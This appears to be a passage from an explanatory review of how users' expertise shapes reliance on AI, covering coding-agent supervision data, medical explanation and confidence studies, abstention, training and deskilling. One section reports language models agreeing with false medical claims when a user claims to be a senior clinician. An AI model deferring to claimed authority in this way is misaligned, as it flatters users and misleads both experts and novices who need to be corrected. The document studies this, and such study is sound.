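Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, uses far more data but measures expertise less directly. It used a model to rate users' expertise and judge whether each session succeeded. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that it had achieved its goal and found at least one firm sign of this, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation.

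Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher 28–33% of the time. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, task value, subject and month, and with users in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Being a programmer mattered less, as people in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%.

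Experts also got more work from each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, and a typical novice prompt to about five. Ma and colleagues found that experts delegated less, but these findings can both be true, because a person can decide exactly what an agent should do and then let it carry out many steps. The difference may also arise because their participants were working with unfamiliar data.

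Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts reached verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, and novices in 4%. Experts got into trouble less often, and usually on more valuable tasks, so the two groups were not recovering from the same problems.

#### Why the data can't show that experts check more

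The expertise rating depends partly on what users ask the agent to verify, how precisely they direct it, and whether they correct the agent or it corrects them. If researchers used this rating to show that experts ask for better checks, they would repeat the mistake in the leaky employee model of building the label from the behaviour they wanted to predict.

Differences in checking could also inflate the gap in verified success between experts and novices. Suppose both groups succeed in 60% of sessions, but half of the experts' successes leave firm evidence, such as a passing test, and only a quarter of the novices' do. Verified success would then be 30% for experts and 15% for novices, which is close to the real figures.

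That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in a looser measure that requires no firm evidence. Novice sessions achieved at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for those rated intermediate or higher. But a model judged this outcome from the same transcripts that supplied the expertise ratings. A user whose session goes smoothly needs less correction and may therefore look more expert. Testing users' knowledge before the session would avoid this problem.

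### Approving actions and stepping in

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience with it, regardless of how well they know the subject. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work an agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

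Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent rather than as weaker supervision. New users can stop an action by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

#### Counting both kinds of intervention

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that people intervened more overall, because it leaves out the requests they refused. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, so they refuse about 3%. Suppose this rate is the same for new and experienced users, and that 80% of new users' turns and 60% of experienced users' turns need manual approval. The total then depends on how many requests each turn brings:

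| Interventions per 100 turns | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Refusals, with 3 requests per turn | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| **Total, with 3 requests per turn** | **12.2** | **14.4** |
| Refusals, with 10 requests per turn | 24 | 18 |
| **Total, with 10 requests per turn** | **29** | **27** |

Experienced users interrupt more, but they would still intervene less in total if there were more than about seven requests per turn. The published figures don't show whether they intervene more or less in total.

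A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people read the requests. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a careful user might refuse it and two others that look doubtful, while a careless user might refuse three at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user has only a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

#### Selection and habit

The most experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users are likely to include many professional programmers who wanted fewer interruptions from the beginning, while people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would separate the effect of experience from these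 differences.

Habit could also explain why more people turned off the requests. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may turn them off because clicking is tedious, without having learned which commands are risky. Anthropic acknowledges that interruptions might rise simply because experienced users attempt harder tasks.

The reasons for interrupting give some support to the selective explanation. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But some interruptions had little to do with errors, such as the 7% in which people had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for new and experienced users, so it is unclear whether the extra interruptions were corrections.

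Anthropic measured how often people stepped in, but not whether they chose the right moments. To show that oversight became more selective with experience, researchers would need to identify the turns that were going wrong and show that experienced users interrupt a larger share of them than new users do, without interrupting many more of the good ones.

#### Supervision before and after the work

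Counting approvals and interruptions also leaves out much of what people do to supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. The paper describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result. Some developers listed things the agent must never delete, or divided the work into small parts that they could test separately. Someone who prepares this carefully may have little reason to interrupt the agent later.

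Preparation varied even among these experienced users. One developer had barely touched the agent's settings and used its default mode, relying instead on awareness of model limits. The developer said it helped to know what the agent usually got right and wrong. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control (2025)*, 67 of 99 experienced developers surveyed said they valued qualities such as correctness and readability when using agents, but this does not show how well they checked the code.

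#### Longer-term chat users delegate less

Data from Anthropic's ordinary chat product seem to point the other way. The March edition of its *Economic Index* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were less likely to hand over a task with little further discussion, although Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might automate more. These handovers made up 29.4% of longer-term users' conversations and 38.1% of newer users' conversations, according to the copy of Anthropic's table in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Longer-term users more often worked through several versions of a task with the AI (28.2% against 24.5%).

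The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. A programmer can let an agent edit files without asking first and still discuss the plan and request several revisions. The people and tasks also differ, since longer-term chat users brought more work tasks and fewer personal questions.

Longer-term chat users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 4 percentage points after Anthropic controlled for task, model, country and type of use. These users may have learned to use the AI better, but early adopters may already have been more skilled, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the result does not show that longer-term users were better at catching its mistakes.

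Future data on approvals will be harder to compare with these figures. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action, unless users or their organisations had chosen otherwise. Running without manual approval is therefore no longer a sign that someone decided to trust the agent. New users also see fewer individual commands, so they depend more on the finished product and the agent's own report to judge its work.

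## How explanations, confidence scores and abstention affect each group

An AI system can add an explanation or a confidence score to its answer, or it can abstain, giving no answer when it is likely to be wrong. Designers hope these features will help people tell good outputs from bad ones, but a feature may only make people follow the AI more often. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors.

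### Explanations for lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on lay people and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 lay people whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI gave a verdict and its confidence, and was right on 10 of the 12. Some participants also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret pictures. The table shows how each version changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

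| Shown with the AI's verdict | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing confidence alone, they raised results by 4.8 points in the first case and lowered them by 6.5 in the second. If people followed explanations equally readily at other levels of AI accuracy, explanations would improve the average result for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. That average gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm.

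Lay people seem to have responded more to the presence of a written explanation than to its quality. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay reader could confirm this from the photograph but would not know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

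The 153 primary-care doctors had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI they were right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made them resilient. But their accuracy had little room to fall, at most about 11 points if their unaided accuracy was similar on the cases the AI got wrong.

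Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Each person saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice, so someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of counting as deferential. The study is therefore much better evidence about lay people than about doctors.

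In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence that convinces them. Some results with specialists fit this. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations, although 20 did worse with the explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning from a language model raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 7.2% compared with an answer alone.

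The primary-care doctors did not follow this pattern. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the AI's prediction and confidence, and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did make the doctors' confidence correlate more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

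### Misleading explanations and medical students

Students who have learned basic medicine but seen few patients may be able to follow a clinical argument but not find the flaw in it. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 111 such students each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw plausible but misleading ones, which often started from true premises.

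Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*. The third column below is calculated from the reported shares of wrong answers.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Chose the wrong option that the misleading explanation promoted | Confidence (out of 3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21% | 20% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 23% | 1.90 |
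| Misleading | 9% | 64% | 1.92 |

Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who saw misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could not use their confidence to decide which answers to check.

Misleading explanations moved about 44% of answers to the option they promoted, while correct explanations raised accuracy by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Simple trust in the AI cannot explain this difference, because students who believed whatever they read would also have gained from the correct explanations, as Xu and colleagues' lay participants did.

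Teng and colleagues kept the explanations similar in length and format, but the misleading ones may have pointed more clearly to one option. Wording certainly affected students' answers, as 82% chose the promoted wrong answer on the most persuasive questions, compared with 42% on less persuasive ones.

The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) links the lack of benefit to evidence that fluent, ready-made answers can leave learners with shallower knowledge. That might explain why students learn little from explanations, but not why they made so little immediate use of correct ones. The trial is good evidence that plausible falsehoods mislead novices, but weaker evidence that correct explanations fail to help them. It included no experienced doctors, so it didn't test whether they would have noticed the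 flaws.

### When a confidence score changes the decision

A confidence score might help novices more than an explanation, because reading a percentage takes no medical knowledge, but the score needs to be well calibrated, meaning that answers marked 90% are right about nine times in ten. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles with AI advice and a confidence score. Well-calibrated scores improved participants' accuracy by 20%, and badly calibrated scores by only 2%. High scores led people to accept wrong advice, and badly calibrated low scores led them to reject correct advice.

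Fregosi and colleagues' published summary doesn't compare experts with novices, but a simple example suggests that the two would benefit differently. Suppose an AI answers a set of yes-or-no questions and gets 95% right in one half and 55% in the other, or 75% overall. A novice gets 50% right in each half, and an expert gets 70%. Both know their own accuracy, and each chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's.

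| | Novice | Specialist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working alone | 50% | 70% |
| AI without scores | 75% | 75% |
| AI with accurate scores | 75% | 82.5% |
| AI with the same scores attached at random | 75% | 72.5% |

The specialist follows the AI when it shows 95% and keeps their own answer when it shows 55%. The novice follows it every time, because even 55% is better than their own 50%. Accurate scores therefore make no difference to the novice unless they can do something else with a doubtful answer, such as look it up, ask someone or leave the question blank. Random scores harm the specialist, who rejects half of the AI's advice for no good reason.

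The confidence a chatbot states, in words or numbers, may not be calibrated. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation (at most 0.124) between stated confidence and accuracy in several models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

### When the AI gives no advice

An AI could also withhold the answers it has little confidence in. If the AI in the example gave no advice on the half where it is right 55% of the time, the specialist would still score 82.5%, without having to interpret confidence scores. The novice would fall from 75% to 72.5%, because they would have to guess on that half. Abstention would help the novice only if it led them to a better source, or if no answer was better than a wrong one.

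Wolczynski and colleagues tested how abstention affects people's response to later advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, choosing an option before they saw the AI's message. The AI advised one group every time but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. This second group had been told that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions the AI advised everyone, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its recommendation.

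| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---:|---:|
| High (top 30%) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Lower | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The fall among people with lower self-ratings could be due to chance. The rise among those with high self-ratings mainly reflects a decline in the group that received constant advice. When their first choice was poor, the share who accepted the advice fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later. With occasional abstention, the share rose from 61% to 67%.

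Participants rated themselves on three questions about financial skill, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention. The result might be different for qualified advisers at a bank.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing so much advice. People who rated themselves highly did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But in the researchers' own analysis, reduced effort accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

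The comparison may also have favoured abstention. On two decisions, the abstention group got no advice, while the always-advised group was advised to choose a different good option, whatever they had picked. That could annoy someone who had already chosen well, although the researchers found no sign that more disagreements reduced acceptance.

The AI abstained at random and all its advice was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. If an AI makes mistakes, people who become more receptive to its advice might also accept more of its mistakes.

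### Showing where to look or what to do

An AI can also give part of the answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, in the working paper *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (discussed in RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?*, 2026). In some games, software showed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as critical. Players also played some games without help.

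Warning players that a moment was critical and showing them the move both improved their play. Showing the move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer over them. One player, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, admitted to getting lazy and trusting the suggested moves "without calculating". After a warning, players did better on the following moves as well.

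Just warning expert players that a position was critical gave them over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Novices gained less from the warning and often needed more explicit help. An expert can often find the right move once warned, while a novice may think for longer and still miss it.

A warning also gives people no wrong answer to copy, so it could be safer for experts when an AI is unreliable. The chess study did not test this because its software was highly accurate. However, people may relax when no warning appears. In Chen's experiment, for example, mammography readers found fewer of the cancers their AI tool had missed when they used the tool than when they worked without it.

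Even a correct answer can be poor advice for a novice. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a chess engine's best move assumes perfect play afterwards. When an assistant can step in only once, they show that it should recommend the move with the highest value of:

immediate reward + expected result if this player continues from the new position

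Suppose a chess player is considering a sacrifice that forces a win, but only if they find the next six moves. This player would find them 30% of the time and lose otherwise. It is better to recommend a quieter move that would lead this player to a win 60% of the time, even though a grandmaster should prefer the sacrifice. In simulated games, advice that accounted for the player's skill in this way beat recommendations from the engine Stockfish in a wide range of settings.

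### Adapting answers to the user

If a warning is enough for experts but not for novices, an AI system could adapt its answers to each user. Xu and colleagues recommend this for medical AI. They suggest showing lay people how uncertain the AI is in each case, and showing clinicians more evidence when their diagnosis differs from the AI's.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that adapts to the user's trust rather than their expertise. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person answered 30 problems, first alone and then with the AI's advice and confidence. After each problem they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

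The AI's confidence scores were well calibrated in the doctors' task, but the doctors' general trust still influenced their decisions. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

An adaptive assistant gave reasons for its advice when users' trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. This cut over-reliance and under-reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

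Low trust is sometimes justified, however. The doctors were right 74% of the time without the AI, and the AI was right 71% of the time, so they had some reason to doubt it. An assistant that responds to doubt by arguing for its answer could talk people out of justified scepticism, especially novices, who are less able to test the arguments.

The assistant also depended on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from behaviour alone, but none reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

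#### Misjudged and claimed expertise

A system that tailors its responses to a user's estimated expertise can show novices the version meant for experts, and this problem is worse when experts are rare. Suppose 20 of every 100 users are experts, and the system classifies 80% of experts and 80% of novices correctly. It will label 16 experts and 16 novices as experts, so half the people who get the expert version will be novices. Those novices may get a brief warning when they needed an answer, or a technical argument they can't test.

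Asking people about their expertise is simpler, but their answers may be wrong or dishonest. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited doctors through an online platform and discarded data from anyone whose unaided accuracy was close to guessing, in case they had lied about their qualifications. A chatbot usually has no such test of its users' skill. Self-ratings are also a poor guide to skill, so even honest users may choose the wrong version.

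Models may also agree too readily with people who claim authority. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* describes a study in which language models were more likely to agree with false medical claims when the prompt's writer claimed to be a senior clinician. The models also accepted more errors in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations, and heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports that they accepted false information in clinical notes 46.1% of the time. GPT-4o was the most robust model, so current models may behave differently. The study does not show whether self-described experts get less accurate answers to ordinary questions.

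An AI that defers to users who claim expertise would especially harm real experts. The trivia teams and the physicians in Rosenbacke's experiment rarely corrected a wrong answer once an AI had agreed with it. So a doctor who mentions their seniority when asking about a mistaken diagnosis may get agreement when they most need to be challenged. A novice who falsely claims to be a doctor may get the same agreement and have less knowledge to catch the error.

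#### Asking for the user's answer first

One design asks every user for an answer before showing the AI's, so the system doesn't have to guess who is an expert and who is a novice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who saw misleading AI advice before answering had 42% lower odds of a correct answer than those without AI. Trainees who made their own judgement before seeing the advice did about as well as those without AI.

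The evidence is less clear for experienced people. When Xu and colleagues showed doctors the AI's written explanations first, the share they classed as deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Across all the versions tested, however, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed wrong recommendations almost as often when they had made their own reading first. Novices may also have only a guess to commit to, whereas the trainee teachers knew something about classrooms.

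## Training people to rely on AI well

An employer often can't change how an AI product presents its answers, but it can train the people who read them. Training can have four aims. A hospital that buys software for finding fractures on X-rays could teach its doctors how AI works, for example that the software learned from past images and can be wrong even when its answer looks certain. It could teach them where this product fails, perhaps on small wrist fractures. It could have them practise checks, such as reading each image before they turn on the software's marks. Or it could build their domain expertise by teaching them to read X-rays better, without mentioning AI.

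A short talk on how AI works may be enough for a doctor who thinks the software never makes mistakes, but it would do little for one who suspects a mistake and can't read the image well enough to find it.

### Courses on how AI works

General courses are the easiest to provide because the same lessons can serve every profession. But earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt them. People who gave themselves high ratings for technical knowledge of AI overestimated their own test scores more, and consultants did worse on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities after an overview of prompting.

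Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

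| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages understate the harm, because the second group also had three cases with correct advice. If those physicians matched the first group on these three cases, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, nearly 29 points below the first group. The physicians were free to ignore the model, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

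The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Without the course, physicians might have lost 28 points on the reasoning score instead of 14, which would mean the training halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 14. The published summary also gives no results by clinical experience, so the course might have helped senior physicians more than junior ones, or the reverse.

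A trial would need to be much larger to answer the question. Suppose untrained physicians follow 30% of wrong recommendations and training cuts this to 20%. Researchers would need about 290 decisions with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly 100 physicians per group if each one sees three such cases. The trial would actually need somewhat more, because one physician's decisions tend to resemble each other.

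Training might also help doctors accept more good advice. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A course could address both problems, but doctors who become more willing to accept correct suggestions may also accept more wrong ones. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians on whether training improves doctors' reasoning when they have access to a language model, but these physicians had all received AI training too.

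### Teaching people where an AI fails

Teaching people about a particular system's weaknesses gives them a reason to doubt some of its answers more than others. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, gave lay people short tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. The model was less dependable on some of the cases because they differed from its training data. An interactive tutorial about that particular model reduced over-reliance on it in those cases, but only among people who were already good at the task.

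A warning, like a confidence score, helps only people who have a better answer or can find one. So lessons on model limits will probably help experts more than novices, unless the lessons also tell them what to do next, such as asking a colleague.

People may take failures more seriously when they experience them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but they still did not check everything they needed to. Each fault in the simulation had a known set of readings to inspect, so the researchers could measure how complete each check was. A chatbot's answer comes with no such list, so people who want to check more may not know what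 to check.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar exercise with a language model. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then practised diagnosis in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They still did not reliably tell when the chatbot was helping them and when it was misleading them. Students at this stage have seen few patients, so the result fits Chiang and Yin's finding that a lesson about the tool can't replace knowledge of the task.

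#### Who should teach it

In *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on junior employees to teach their seniors, even though juniors often take up new software first. In interviews, they asked 78 junior consultants who had taken part in the GPT-4 experiment how they would deal with managers' worries about the technology, such as inaccurate answers.

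The juniors had plenty of ideas, but many contradicted the advice of AI specialists. They lacked a deep understanding of what the model could do. They also proposed changing people's habits on a single project, such as agreeing when to use the model, more often than changing the system itself or how the firm deployed it. The interviews date from 2023, when almost nobody had used such a model for long, so juniors today may know more. But they still have less domain expertise than the people they would be teaching, so they are less likely to have noticed the model's subtler mistakes in their field.

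### Practising one's own judgement first

Employers can also train people to follow a routine, such as deciding on their own answer before looking at the AI's. Most of the evidence on this comes from software that imposes the routine, which is a little different from people having to keep it up themselves.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, slowed people down as they made decisions about nutrition by having them answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. Together these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing advice and an explanation immediately, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the analysis combined the designs, so it is hard to say how much each one reduced over-reliance.

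Kokje and colleagues asked people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man. Their AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically in half of the trials and had to request it in the other half, which they did only 27% of the time. When they had to ask, they were slightly less accurate on pairs the AI got right and somewhat more accurate on pairs it got wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

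Kokje and colleagues conclude that separating people's judgement from the advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. The results of their last experiment are more complicated. Its 86 participants sometimes saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs, and sometimes answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The table shows the published percentages as errors per 1,000 decisions.

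| Type of error | Verdict shown with the photographs | Own answer first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong although the AI was right | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong after seeing the AI's wrong verdict | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's mistake independently, so saw no verdict | – | 19 |
| **All errors** | **77** | **68** |

Answering first reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance on the advice people saw. But people shared more errors with the AI than before (28 against 21). They made 19 of the 28 without the AI's influence, and nothing prompted them to recheck those answers. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

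When people disagreed with the AI, they handled it fairly well, keeping 84% of their correct answers and giving up 59% of their wrong ones. However, they were no more confident after correctly switching to the AI's answer than after making a mistake.

#### Who pays for greater caution

None of these participants checked faces for a living, so the experiments don't show how experts would respond. The earlier worked example suggests that the same training could help experts and hurt novices. Out of 100 cases, the expert had 17 correct answers that the AI disputed and 12 wrong answers that it could correct, while the novice had 12 and 32, respectively. Suppose training reduces the share of contradicting advice that each of them follows by 10 percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong. The expert then keeps 1.7 more correct answers but misses 1.2 more corrections, so accuracy rises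 by half a percentage point. The novice keeps 1.2 more correct answers but misses 3.2 more corrections, so accuracy falls by 2 percentage points.

In this example, over-reliance therefore harms the expert more than the novice, while general caution harms the novice more. A routine that hides the AI's verdict whenever it agrees with the user's would also leave more shared mistakes for the novice (8 per 100 cases) than for the expert (3 per 100).

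### Whether novices learn the subject while using AI

Domain expertise would help with most of these problems, but novices may fail to acquire it if an AI does the work they would have learned from. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

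Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and the researchers asked them to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. All participants then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without using AI.

On average, the group with AI scored 4.15 points lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. But everyone in the AI group finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off between finishing and understanding among people who supervised agents.

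The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs for checking an AI's work. One likely reason is that people without AI made more mistakes of their own and had to fix them. They typically ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for people with AI, and more of their errors involved ideas specific to Trio. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

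#### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had worked.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or confirm their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
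| Got code from the AI, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. The people who most often asked the AI to confirm code scored lowest. Their requests may look like careful verification, but they had left the checking to the AI as well as the writing.

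These results don't establish that novices should ask for explanations, because people chose their own way of working, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the best-scoring one had only two people. Only an experiment that assigns people to ways of working could show whether asking for explanations helps.

The quiz came right after a task that participants had no reason to remember, so the study can't show how much a junior employee learns over a year. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, but they plausibly expect them to do more harm than the chat assistant they studied, because agents require even less thought from the user.

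#### Other subjects and longer delays

Studies in other subjects mostly agree. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in all, AI improved people's results while they had it and worsened them afterwards. The harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions rather than hints. The loss can last for weeks. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

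AI help may also weaken people's willingness to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 of them had an AI assistant for some of the problems. On the problems without the assistant, they did worse than people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems, which the researchers treated as a sign of lower persistence because wrong answers carried no penalty. Fraction problems are very different from professional work, but if the same happens there, it would affect vigilance as well as skill, because many checks require someone to keep looking after finding nothing at first.

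A trainee's AI-assisted work is a poor guide to what the trainee can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Predictions based on the assisted period overestimated how well people who had used the help would do without it. People who put in more independent effort during that period improved more. The study also varied the cost of asking for help, and people asked more often when it was lower, so a small obstacle may be enough to make trainees try on their own first.

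### Whether experienced people lose skill

Experts could lose their skills through lack of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most discussed evidence. The researchers studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

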